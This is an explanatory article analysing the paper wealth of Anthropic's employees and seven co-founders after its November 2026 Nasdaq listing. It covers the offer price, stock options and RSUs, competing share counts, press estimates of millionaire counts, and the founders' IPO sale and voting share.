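# Employee and Founder Wealth from Anthropic's 2026 IPO

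## The listing and how Anthropic's staff came to own stock

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Like most young technology firms, Anthropic had paid its employees partly in stock, and the listing gave that stock its first public price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited outside estimates that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees were millionaires on paper by the end of that day, and put each co-founder's fortune above $20 billion.

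Buyers in the IPO paid an offer price of $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) announced the price on the evening of 18 November, along with a sale size of 980 million shares, for a total of $81.3 billion. A day earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had listed 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale was the largest IPO on record, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

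Anthropic (2026) gave a larger figure for the proceeds, $93.5 billion, in its closing statement of 20 November. This includes another 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, which they used in full. Seven companies, including Google and NVIDIA, bought a further $26.0 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale alongside the IPO.

Very little of this money went to people who already owned shares. Existing stockholders sold 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the public sale and received about $2.0 billion before fees. Anthropic issued the rest as new shares and kept the proceeds. The staff fortunes reported in the press are therefore almost entirely the estimated value of stock that staff still hold.

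### The share price since the listing

Anthropic and its banks set the offer price, but buyers and sellers set the price once trading opens. The first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, 34% above the offer. Within about half an hour the stock was near $97, and it closed at $97.17, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. Technology shares generally fell that day, with the Nasdaq Composite index down 2.3%.

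The following week the stock fell below the offer price, touching $73.85, and then rebounded. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported that it rose 15.9% on Monday 30 November, to its first close above $100. That rise implies a close of about $91.85 on Friday 27 November. CNBC described Friday's gain as double-digit too, so the previous close, on Wednesday 25 November, must have been about $83.50 or lower.

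*Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest close as $119.68, with a high of $123.18. EconoTimes published the article at about 1 p.m. New York time on 3 December, three hours before the market closes, so the closing price may well be from the day before.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Against the offer price | Value of 100,000 shares |
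| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | | $8.3 million |
| 19 November (first close) | $97.17 | +17% | $9.7 million |
| 27 November (derived from the next close) | about $91.85 | +11% | $9.2 million |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% | $10.6 million |
| 2 or 3 December | $119.68 | +44% | $12.0 million |

The last column shows paper wealth, the value of a holding at the current share price, before any sale, tax or fall in price. Someone who held 100,000 shares throughout had $9.7 million on paper at the first close, about $7.4 million at the low point a week later and $12.0 million in early December. They could not have spent those sums, because tax takes part of them and a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after an IPO, can delay the sale. Two accurate reports can therefore give very different figures for the same employee's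 wealth if they use prices from different days.

### Options, restricted stock units and vesting

Anthropic's staff hold two main kinds of award. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price the company fixes on the day it grants the option, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give its holder a free share once they have met stated conditions. Employees earn both kinds by vesting, which usually means staying for a set time. American technology firms commonly vest awards over four years, so someone who leaves after two keeps about half. Private companies often attach a second condition to RSUs, such as an IPO, so that nobody receives shares, and a tax bill for them, before there is a market to sell in.

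Anthropic's final prospectus, the legal document that describes the company and the offering to buyers, lists the totals for both options and RSUs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reported them as 1.774 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.027 billion RSUs whose holders had not yet completed the required service on 19 November. The $232.5 billion is the value of all those shares at $83 each, before exercise costs and tax.

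The holder of an option at the average exercise price pays Anthropic $2.91 for a share worth $83 at the offer price, a gain of $80.09. For 100,000 such options, the holder pays $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million and gains $8,009,000 before tax. At the first close of $97.17, the gain on each option is $94.26. A vested RSU has no exercise price, so it is worth the full $83 or $97.17. The difference in value between an option and an RSU is small at these prices, since $2.91 is only 3.5% of the offer price.

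American tax law penalises options with an exercise price below the share's fair value on the day of the grant, so companies normally set the exercise price at that value. As a company becomes more valuable, people who join later therefore get options that cost more to exercise and have less room to gain.

Anthropic started in 2021 with seven founders, and had a safety team before it had a product. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300 staff. Fortune (2026) put its value at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Investors bought in at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, according to Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, and at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly sixteen times the March 2025 figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) is the best guide to the share price shortly before the listing. Dividing $998 billion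 by about 16.94 billion shares gives roughly $59 a share in June.

Any option Anthropic granted in June at an exercise price of $59 was worth $24 at the offer price, compared with $80.09 for the average option.

Late hires also tend to receive fewer shares, because employers generally set awards in dollars and convert them into shares at the current price. Suppose two colleagues with the same work and salary, hired a few years apart, each receive RSUs worth $300,000 on the day of the grant, one when a share is worth $3 and the other when it is worth $59. The first gets 100,000 units and the second about 5,085. At $83 a share, the first award is worth $8.3 million and the second $422,000. The $300,000 is invented, but $3 is close to the average exercise price of Anthropic's options and $59 is the June price.

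The average exercise price of $2.91 also indicates roughly when Anthropic granted most of the options. Because exercise prices cannot be negative, an average that low means that at most about 5% of the options have exercise prices of $59 or more, and at most 29% have exercise prices of $10 or more. Most of the options must therefore date from when Anthropic valued its shares far lower. Employees who joined in 2026 probably hold mainly RSUs.

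That would be the usual pattern, because options with a high exercise price are a risky form of pay. When the share price fell 11%, from $83 to $73.85, an option with an exercise price of $2.91 also lost about 11% of its value, but one at $59 would have lost 38%. If the price had dropped below $59, nobody would have had a reason to exercise that option, while an RSU would still have delivered a share of some value.

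Anthropic created two classes of stock for its employees and co-founders that carry votes but no economic rights. Under the share structure Anthropic set out on 17 November, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few limited matters. A company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither class adds to the fortunes reported in the press, and the founders' voting power does not show how large their financial stakes are.

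### Two ways of counting the shares

At the first close, Cameron valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, valued it at about $1.76 trillion. The figures differ because a company's value is its share price times its number of shares, and there are two defensible ways to count Anthropic's shares.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, took both from the final prospectus. Their newsletter, which works from company filings, put the shares in existence after the IPO and the private sale at 13.22 billion. The wider count adds the shares that Anthropic may yet have to issue:

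- shares for employees' options and unvested RSUs;
- shares for Amazon, which holds notes that convert into stock;
- shares that Anthropic already owes under donation matching, its programme of adding company equity to shares that employees give to charity;
- shares that it held back when it bought other companies.

Including these brings the total to 18.14 billion shares. Multiplying that total by the price of $97.17 a share gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.76 trillion, which matches the higher figure.

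The lower figure, the $1.27 trillion reported in the press, fits almost as well. At the first close, 13.22 billion shares were worth slightly more, $1.28 trillion. The difference probably comes from an older share count. Before the final prospectus appeared, Cape Fear Advisors had used a count of 13.09 billion, which predates the enlargement of the sale and gives $1.27 trillion at $97.17 a share. After the banks used their option, there were 13.37 billion shares, worth $1.30 trillion. A narrower count of 12.37 billion leaves out about 847 million shares that Anthropic placed in a Public Benefit Fund, because a wholly owned subsidiary holds them and accountants do not treat them as outstanding.

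The two main share counts differ by 4.9 billion shares. Staff awards account for more than half of the difference, with options adding about 1.7 billion shares and RSUs about 1 billion. Amazon's notes account for about 1.5 billion. The wider count includes options by the treasury method, which assumes that the company spends the money from exercised options on buying back its own shares. With an exercise price of $2.91 and a share price of $83, every 100 options add about 96.5 shares.

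Press reports often leave out which share count they use. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in headlines by midday on 10 November, the day Anthropic published its price range of $70 to $78 per share. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Associated Press, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion, which is the fully diluted value at the offer price. Counting only existing shares, the value would have been $1.10 trillion.

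An article that mixes fully diluted values with values based only on existing shares can make a fall look larger than it was. Cameron writes that the company's value went briefly above $2 trillion on the first day and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", a loss of more than a third. But the share price fell only 13% from its open to its close. The $2 trillion figure is fully diluted, and the closing value on the same basis was $1.76 trillion. Nolan seems to have mixed the two measures as well, giving $1.76 trillion at the first close and a later slide "closer to a $1 trillion market cap". Even at the low of $73.85, the fully diluted value was $1.34 trillion, while the existing shares alone were worth about $1 trillion.

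Investors in private companies normally quote fully diluted valuations, so the pre-listing valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 is comparable to the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price rather than the $1.10 trillion one.

The choice of share count matters when estimating a fortune from a percentage stake. One per cent of the shares in existence is 132 million shares, worth $12.8 billion at the first close. One per cent of the fully diluted total is 181 million shares, worth $17.6 billion. Multiplying a stake measured on the narrower count by the fully diluted valuation overstates its value by 37%. An employee who knows how many shares she has doesn't need a percentage, since she can multiply that number by the price.

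## The 5,300 employees and the estimates of their wealth

Anthropic's filings show how many options and RSUs its staff hold in total, but not how many each person holds. Even among the seven co-founders, only Dario and Daniela Amodei appear in the pay tables, because Anthropic counts no other co-founder as an executive officer (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). Outsiders can therefore calculate the awards' total value fairly precisely, but to say how many employees are millionaires, they have to guess how Anthropic divided the awards.

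### The published estimates

Most counts of Anthropic's millionaires seem to go back to Hill (Hill.com in some reports), a firm that invests in private companies. Reuters published Hill's figures on 18 November and CNN did on 19 November. Cameron, citing CNN, reports that nearly every employee is worth more than $1 million, up to 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts the number of millionaires at about 5,100, or 96% of the staff. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives the unrounded figure for those above $100 million as 598, excluding the co-founders, at the offer price of $83.

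Cameron describes these estimates as model-based but does not explain the model. Any such model depends on assumptions about when employees joined, how large an award each received, what a share was worth at the time and how much stock they have since sold or given away. Nobody outside Anthropic has made an actual count, so even a number as exact as 598 is a result of those assumptions.

CNBC reported on 19 November that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Fore also puts the combined wealth of all employees at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, repeated the $232 billion figure the same day.

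Steven Rattner, who ran President Obama's auto industry task force, gave a much larger total. His chart, posted after the first day of trading and described in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), put the stakes of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion.

Another estimate, by Andrew Benson, put employee options and RSUs at $331 billion, an average of $62 million each, if the company listed at a valuation of $2 trillion. The economics writer Noah Smith quoted these figures three days after the listing in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026). He then scaled them down to the lower market price and wrote of 350 to 400 people with more than $100 million.

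| Estimate | Price or valuation used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hill, from Cameron, IANS and Fore | $83 | About 5,100 people above $1 million, up to 2,800 above $10 million, 598 above $100 million |
| CNBC, from Fore | $83 | At least 400 people above $100 million |
| Fore, 19 November | $83 | $232 billion in total, $44 million on average |
| Rattner, from Herbst | $97.17 | $433 billion in total, including the co-founders |
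| Benson, from Smith | $2 trillion | $331 billion in total, $62 million on average |
| Smith, 22 November | about $89 | 350 to 400 people above $100 million |

### Rebuilding the total from the prospectus

Fore's $232 billion equals the value of the 1.774 billion options and 1.027 billion RSUs in the final prospectus at $83 each. Dividing that by 5,300 employees gives the $44 million per employee.

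This calculation counts each option as a full share and ignores its exercise price. Exercising all the options would cost their holders about $5.2 billion, which lowers the total by only 2%, to $227 billion, and the average to $42.9 million. After exercise costs, the same awards were worth $267 billion at the first close of $97.17 and $330 billion at the early December price of $119.68.

Cameron used rounder counts from an earlier version of the filing, with about 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other awards. Those counts give $235 billion at $83 a share and $277 billion at $97.17, again after exercise costs. The gap between 1.1 billion and 1.027 billion may be RSUs that became shares at the listing, since the lower figure covers only people who had not yet completed their required service.

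Benson's pool, estimated for a hypothetical $2 trillion listing, is also close to what the prospectus implies. At the early December share price of about $120, the awards come to $331 billion.

The total value of the awards is well established at any given price, but it is less clear that this total is the wealth of 5,300 employees.

### What the $232 billion counts and leaves out

The largest problem is that none of the 1.027 billion RSUs in the calculation had vested by 19 November. At $83 they account for $85 billion, or 37% of the total. Employees who resign normally lose their unvested awards, so this part is closer to future pay than to savings. The options alone were worth $142 billion after exercise costs, or $26.8 million per employee. Some of the options had presumably not vested either, so even that figure overstates what employees had already earned from their outstanding awards.

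Counting the shares that employees already own outright, however, would raise the estimates. When an employee exercises an option or receives the share from an RSU, the company no longer counts the award as outstanding, and the employee holds an ordinary share instead. The totals from Fore, Rattner and Benson all match the outstanding awards alone, so none of them seems to include these shares. The omission matters most for the earliest employees, who have had the most time to exercise their options. Some of them could have much more wealth than their remaining awards are worth.

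The total also excludes cash from earlier sales. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back stock from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, at its March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million. The whole buyback was worth several hundred million dollars, which is small compared with $232 billion.

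The buyback also shows that people who have left Anthropic still hold its stock, and Cameron accordingly writes of thousands of current and former employees becoming millionaires on paper. The 1.774 billion includes any options that former employees hold, so dividing it by 5,300 attributes those options to current employees. The resulting error is probably modest, because companies commonly give people who leave only a few months to exercise vested options before they expire, and those people forfeit their unvested RSUs.

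The co-founders make even less difference to this total. Their fortunes consist almost entirely of ordinary shares, which are not among the staff awards. Each holds 237 to 241 million of these shares, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Gerut reported that in 2026 Anthropic also granted each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million RSUs, and that the other five appear to have received the same. For all seven, that makes about 30 million awards, roughly 1% of the staff total. Grants from earlier years would add to this, but too little to change the total much.

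The $232 billion figure is a good estimate of what Anthropic's outstanding staff awards were worth at the offer price, but a rougher estimate of what its employees owned. It includes at least $85 billion in awards they had not yet earned, and it leaves out their ordinary shares, whose value is unknown.

### The average and the typical employee

The median Anthropic employee probably has close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the $44 million average. Hill counts up to 2,800 employees with more than $10 million. In a ranking of all 5,300 by wealth, the middle employee would be number 2,650, only about 150 places above the $10 million line.

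If 2,800 of the employees have more than $10 million each, the remaining 2,500 have at most $25 billion combined, or about 11% of the $232 billion. The 2,800 would then hold at least 89%, an average of at least about $74 million each.

This spread is mainly due to when employees were hired. Benson's estimate splits the staff by the year they joined. His figures assume a $331 billion pool, so the last column scales them down to the $232 billion pool at the offer price.

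| Year hired | People | Wealth each at $2 trillion | Scaled to the offer price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2023 | 300 to 500 | $110 million to $400 million | $77 million to $280 million |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200 million to $300 million | $140 million to $210 million |
| 2025 | 1,360 | $70 million to $95 million | $49 million to $67 million |
| 2026 | 3,000 | $10 million to $20 million | $7 million to $14 million |

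On these figures, no employee has the "typical" wealth of about $44 million. More than half of the staff joined in 2026 and have far less, and everyone else has more. The difference between an employee with $10 million and one with $150 million may be little more than two years of seniority.

Benson's estimates for the groups add up to between about $246 billion and $581 billion at the $2 trillion valuation, depending on whether one uses the low or high end of every headcount and wealth range. The $331 billion pool is closer to the low total, so the lower figures in each range are safer. Oddly, the low estimate for people hired by 2023 is below the one for people hired in 2024. This may be partly because the earliest employees have exercised many of their options, which would remove that stock from the pool Benson was dividing.

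Hill and Benson agree reasonably well. Benson counts about 2,300 people hired by the end of 2025, all averaging well above $10 million at the offer price. Hill's 2,800 would then be those people plus some 500 of the better-paid hires of 2026. Benson also counts about 940 people hired by the end of 2024, which fits IANS's figure of fewer than 1,000 staff at that date. But I expect both started from the same filing and headcounts, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

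### Four hundred or six hundred people above $100 million

CNBC's "at least 400" is consistent with Hill's 598, but readers will take it to mean somewhat more than 400, and 598 is about 50% higher than 400. Fore used one figure on 19 November and the other on 23 November.

Both estimates use a share price of $83, so the price does not explain the difference. The choice of data on the rest of the staff does not seem to explain it either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*, attributes the figure of 5,100 millionaires to CNBC as well, which suggests that CNBC may have had Hill's figures, or a similar model, and was more cautious about the top group. CNBC may instead have counted only early hires, while Hill counted everyone except the co-founders. A senior researcher or executive who joined in 2025 could then appear in Hill's count but not in CNBC's.

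The prospectus does not show how many employees have more than $100 million. At $83 a share, $100 million equals about 1.2 million RSUs, or 1.25 million options at the average exercise price. For 598 people to have that much from awards alone, they would need at least 26% of all outstanding awards. For 400 people, the minimum is 17%. Either is possible in a company where the first thousand hires received most of the stock. An early employee who had exercised most of her options could also have more than $100 million, mostly in ordinary shares, with few awards left.

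Smith's estimate of 350 to 400 people is lower still, even though the share price had risen to about $89 by the close on 20 November. Smith gives no calculation for it. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than several hundred people, and the figure of 600 depends on Hill's model alone.

Some of the more striking comparisons depend on which estimate of the number of centimillionaires is right. Fore uses the estimate of 598 to say that Anthropic has more centimillionaires than Los Angeles, London or Paris. Smith makes the Los Angeles comparison only for a company worth $2 trillion, and equates 350 to 400 centimillionaires with the number in Houston, Dallas and Austin combined.

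### How the count of millionaires moves with the price

An employee with only RSUs needed 12,049 of them to have $1 million at the offer price, or 10,292 at the first close. Employees with options needed more, and how many more depended on the exercise price. The last column uses $59, the estimated share price in June.

| Share price | RSUs | Options at $2.91 | Options at $59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
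| $73.85 (low in the week after the listing) | 13,541 | 14,097 | 67,341 |
| $83.00 (offer price) | 12,049 | 12,486 | 41,667 |
| $97.17 (first close) | 10,292 | 10,609 | 26,199 |
| $119.68 (early December) | 8,356 | 8,564 | 16,480 |

These thresholds help test the claim that 96% of staff are millionaires. Someone hired in June, when a share was worth about $59, needed an award of about $711,000 to reach 12,049 RSUs. That is large but not implausible for an engineer at a leading AI company, particularly since it would normally vest over four years. Someone hired in September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, needed an award of only about $130,000, or a little more if there were fewer shares then. Nearly everyone who joined before 2026 probably passed $1 million easily. The claim is less certain for the most recent hires and for staff in jobs with smaller stock awards.

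The 96% also almost certainly includes unvested awards. On the usual four-year schedule, a person who joined less than a year before the listing had earned at most a quarter of their grant. To have $1 million in vested RSUs, they would have needed a grant of about 48,200 units, worth $2.8 million at the June price. Benson estimates that the company hired 3,000 people in 2026, more than half of its workforce. A count of vested stock alone could not come close to 96% unless nearly all of them received grants of that size.

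Only about 200 employees are not yet millionaires, so a higher share price can add few more. It has a much larger effect on the number of employees with more than $10 million. On Benson's figures, the 3,000 people hired in 2026, the largest group on the staff, had between $7 million and $14 million each at the offer price and between $10 million and $20 million at the early December price. Hill's count of 2,800 people above $10 million could therefore have risen to 4,000 or more by early December, without anyone receiving another share. A fall in the price would reverse this just as quickly.

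### The $430 billion headline

Fore reported in a headline on 23 November that Anthropic's staff had gained $430 billion "overnight". Four days earlier, Fore had reported $232 billion. Most of the difference comes from adding the co-founders.

The $430 billion is Rattner's $433 billion, rounded down. Herbst notes that Rattner's chart attributes $163 billion of it to the co-founders, which leaves $270 billion for everyone else. That is close to the value of the awards in the prospectus, which were worth $272 billion at the first close, before exercise costs. The $270 billion and the $232 billion therefore describe the same awards, priced at $97.17 and $83 a share. At $97.17, the co-founders' $163 billion is about 240 million shares each, which is within the range that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives.

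The word "overnight" is harder to defend, because the $433 billion was the value of everything the group held, and most of it existed before the IPO. The share price rose by $14.17 between the evening of 18 November and the first close, a gain of about $63 billion for the co-founders and the rest of the staff together. Even measured from the June price of $59, the gain was around $170 billion, and it took five months.

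Fore also reported that the total had fallen closer to $350 billion once the stock was back at about $88. That seems to be a mistake, because it would be a 19% drop from $433 billion, and the share price had fallen only 9% from the first close. At $88, the same holdings would be worth about $392 billion.

### Staff wealth at SpaceX and Google

SpaceX is the closest comparison. It went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, somewhat above Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees then had stakes worth more than $100 million, and thousands, from welders to executives, became millionaires.

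Anthropic's listing made about as many centimillionaires as SpaceX's if CNBC's figure of 400 is right, and about 50% more if Hill's 598 is. The SpaceX figure includes former employees, and Hill's figure apparently does not, so counting both the same way would put Anthropic further ahead. Smith calls it "just unprecedented" for several hundred employees of one company to become this rich, though SpaceX had come close five months earlier.

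Anthropic stands out for how few people share the money and how quickly they gained it. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and has a far larger workforce. Anthropic was five years old, and between 8% and 11% of its employees had more than $100 million in wealth.

Google's IPO in August 2004, long the standard example of one that enriched ordinary staff, valued the whole company at about $23 billion at the offer price, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. That is less than a fifth of the $232 billion in awards that Anthropic's staff held at Anthropic's offer price.

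## The seven co-founders

Outsiders can value the co-founders' stakes far more precisely than those of other staff. All seven sold stock in the IPO, and American rules require a company to disclose how many shares each seller owns. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the share counts for 30 September from Anthropic's first public filing, dated 26 October. The last two columns subtract the 3,378,378 shares each founder sold in the IPO and value the rest at $83 each.

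| Co-founder | Role | Shares on 30 September | Shares after the sale | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | 240.8 million | $20.0 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 million | 239.5 million | $19.9 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | 239.0 million | $19.8 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | 238.9 million | $19.8 billion |
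| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 million | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | 228.4 million | $19.0 billion |

McCandlish's figure is doubtful. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a range of 237 to 241 million shares for each founder after the sale, which fits the other six but not him. Anthropic may have raised his count in a later version of the filing. *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* (Varghese, 2026) put the seven stakes at $139 billion at the offer price, about $1 billion more than the table's total. About 12 million more shares for McCandlish would account for the difference.

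The table omits Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding. The company says he "is often referred to as a co-founder", but its definition of "co-founders" excludes him, and he does not belong to the joint company through which the seven vote. His stake is not public, and press totals for the co-founders leave it out.

### Why the stakes are nearly equal

According to the filing, which Gerut quotes, "each co-founder is paid equal compensation." The Amodeis each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Each of the seven also has 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs vesting by late November.

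This policy explains only a small part of the equality, because those awards make up 2.8 million of each founder's roughly 240 million shares. The other 99% is ordinary stock, most of which presumably dates from 2021, when the seven must have divided the company about equally.

Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, said it was unusual to pay all founders the same and expected their pay to depend more on their positions over time. There was little sign of that by the IPO. The chief executive had slightly fewer shares than the head of interpretability research, who studies how the models work internally.

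Some of the remaining differences come from gifts. Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them. With them, his count would be about 245 million, the most of the seven. Daniela Amodei's count includes about 264,500 options and RSUs that belong to her spouse.

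### From $14 billion to $28 billion each

Before the filing, estimates of the founders' wealth depended on guesses about their stakes. In late May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Forbes estimated each founder's net worth at about $16.6 billion, assuming each owned just over 1.7% of the company, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026).

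The filing showed that this was too high. Lichtenberg estimated each stake at about 1.4% of the fully diluted total. At $58.90 a share, the price in the same funding round, the stakes were worth between $13.7 billion and $14.4 billion. Even that range overstated their value, because the investors in that round bought preferred stock, which had rights that the founders' common stock lacked.

On 18 November, after Anthropic set the offer price, Forbes raised its estimate of each founder's fortune to about $19.9 billion. Fore, who cites this figure, writes that the fortunes were expected to "roughly double", but the offer price was only 41% above the spring round's price.

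| Date (2026) | Basis | Each co-founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Forbes, at a company valuation of $965 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 26 October | Lichtenberg, at $58.90 a share | $13.7 billion to $14.4 billion |
| 18 November | Forbes, at $83 | $19.9 billion |
| 19 November | Dario Amodei's shares at the first close, $97.17 | $23.1 billion |
| Week after the listing | The same shares at the low, $73.85 | $17.5 billion |
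| 2 or 3 December | The same shares at $119.68 | $28.4 billion |

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* gives a slightly higher figure after the listing, about $24 billion each. Its $166 billion total is also slightly above the $163 billion in Rattner's chart for the first close. The small gap could come from using a different share price or from counting the cash the founders had received.

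Forbes's $19.9 billion includes the shares that the founders have pledged to charity. At $83 a share, it corresponds to about 240 million shares, which is a founder's whole stake. Deducting the 80% that each founder has pledged would have left about $4 billion. Counting the pledged shares is reasonable while the founders still own them, especially as the pledge is not legally binding. A careful estimate should exclude the 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei has already given away, but they were worth only about $380 million at the offer price, too little to tell from a rounded figure whether Forbes excluded them.

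These sums differ from the founders' net worth because they leave out tax, debts, other investments and proceeds from any earlier sales. They also leave out most of the RSUs that Anthropic granted the founders in 2026, but those would add only about 1% to each stake.

The share price matters far more than any of these omissions. Each $1 change in the price changes Dario Amodei's wealth by $237 million. At the early December price, his stake was worth almost as much as that of OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who testified in May that his was worth nearly $30 billion.

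### The sale in the IPO

Anthropic named all seven founders as sellers in its filing of 26 October but left the number of shares blank. *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that the company filled in the number on 10 November and added a price range of $70 to $78. The founders were the only existing shareholders to sell shares in the IPO.

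Each founder seems to have decided to raise $250 million and divided that sum by the expected price of $74, the middle of the range, to get 3,378,378 shares. At that price, the shares come to $249,999,972, and one more would have taken the total past $250 million.

The founders then kept the number of shares they were selling fixed when the price rose. At $83 a share, each founder received $280.4 million, and the seven together received $1.963 billion, before the banks' fees and tax. Strong demand brought each founder about $30 million more than planned. The founders' part of the public sale fell from 2.9% to 2.1% because Anthropic enlarged the offering and sold all the extra shares itself.

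Each founder sold about 1.4% of their stake for $280 million, 200 times a founder's annual salary. This was probably the most important sum in the IPO for the founders, because it was cash and their wealth had been almost entirely on paper.

### The charge of cashing out

Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the stock first fell below the offer price on Tuesday 24 November. The next day Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, accused the founders of getting "obscenely rich" while ordinary investors' shares lost value. He suggested that the founders "saw the writing on the wall" even before the IPO, as public support for AI collapsed around the midterm elections, but conceded that nobody could determine their motives.

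The founders' sale price was set before public trading began, so the headline is wrong that they sold while the stock was falling. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reconstructs the timing from the final prospectus and the Amodeis' insider filings. Anthropic filed the prospectus, which included the $83 price and the founders' sales, at 6:05 a.m. New York time on 19 November. The first public trade came at 11:50 a.m. The banks paid for the founders' shares on 20 November, at the price already set.

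The confusion probably comes from the date of the insider filings. Directors and senior officers must report a trade in their company's stock on Form 4 within two business days. The Amodeis filed theirs on 23 November, so news of a sale agreed the previous week reached many readers just as the stock dropped. Both forms list $83 as the price the banks paid in the IPO. As of 26 November, according to Novaknown, none of Anthropic's eight officers and directors had reported an open-market sale.

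The other five founders are not executive officers, so there are no comparable forms for them. But the lock-up barred all seven founders from selling more shares until about 180 days after the listing.

Tangermann's suggestion that the founders foresaw trouble does not fit the dates well either. Anthropic had named them as sellers eight days before the midterms, though it gave the amount a week after. Investors ordered about six times the shares on offer, so if the founders had expected a collapse, they could have tried to sell far more than 1.4% of their stock. Each kept a stake that lost about $7 billion on paper between the first trade and the 24 November close of $81.91. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for about $5 million.

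The founders would also have made more by selling later. Each sold shares for $280 million that were worth $328 million at the first close and $404 million at the early December price.

Novaknown makes a better criticism, about who could buy at $83. The banks sold the IPO shares to clients they chose, and most of the public had to wait for the open market, where the first trade was at $111.50. A buyer at that price was down 27% by the close on 24 November, while the founders had their $280 million in cash.

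That inequality is real, but it did little for the founders. A low offer price costs the sellers money and benefits the clients who receive shares. If the shares had sold at $111.50 instead of $83, each founder would have received another $96 million. Anthropic gave up far more, because it sold about 956 million shares in the main offering, while the founders together sold 23.6 million.

The sale shows that the founders wanted some cash and took their first chance to get it through a public listing. They also knew more about the company than any buyer did, as founders always do, but they disclosed the planned amount nine days before trading began, so buyers could take it into account.

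### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Founders normally lose votes when they sell stock. At companies such as Meta, for example, the founder's extra votes are attached to special shares that he owns. Anthropic used the Class F share to separate its founders' votes from their wealth.

The seven own about an eighth of Anthropic's existing shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that a stake of that size would have given them only limited influence once Anthropic had public shareholders. The Class F share, which has no economic rights, instead gives their joint company, the Founder LLC, 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. All other voting shares together have the remaining 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. The founders' own Class A shares, the ordinary kind sold in the IPO, count towards that 49.9%, so the founders hold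 somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote in total.

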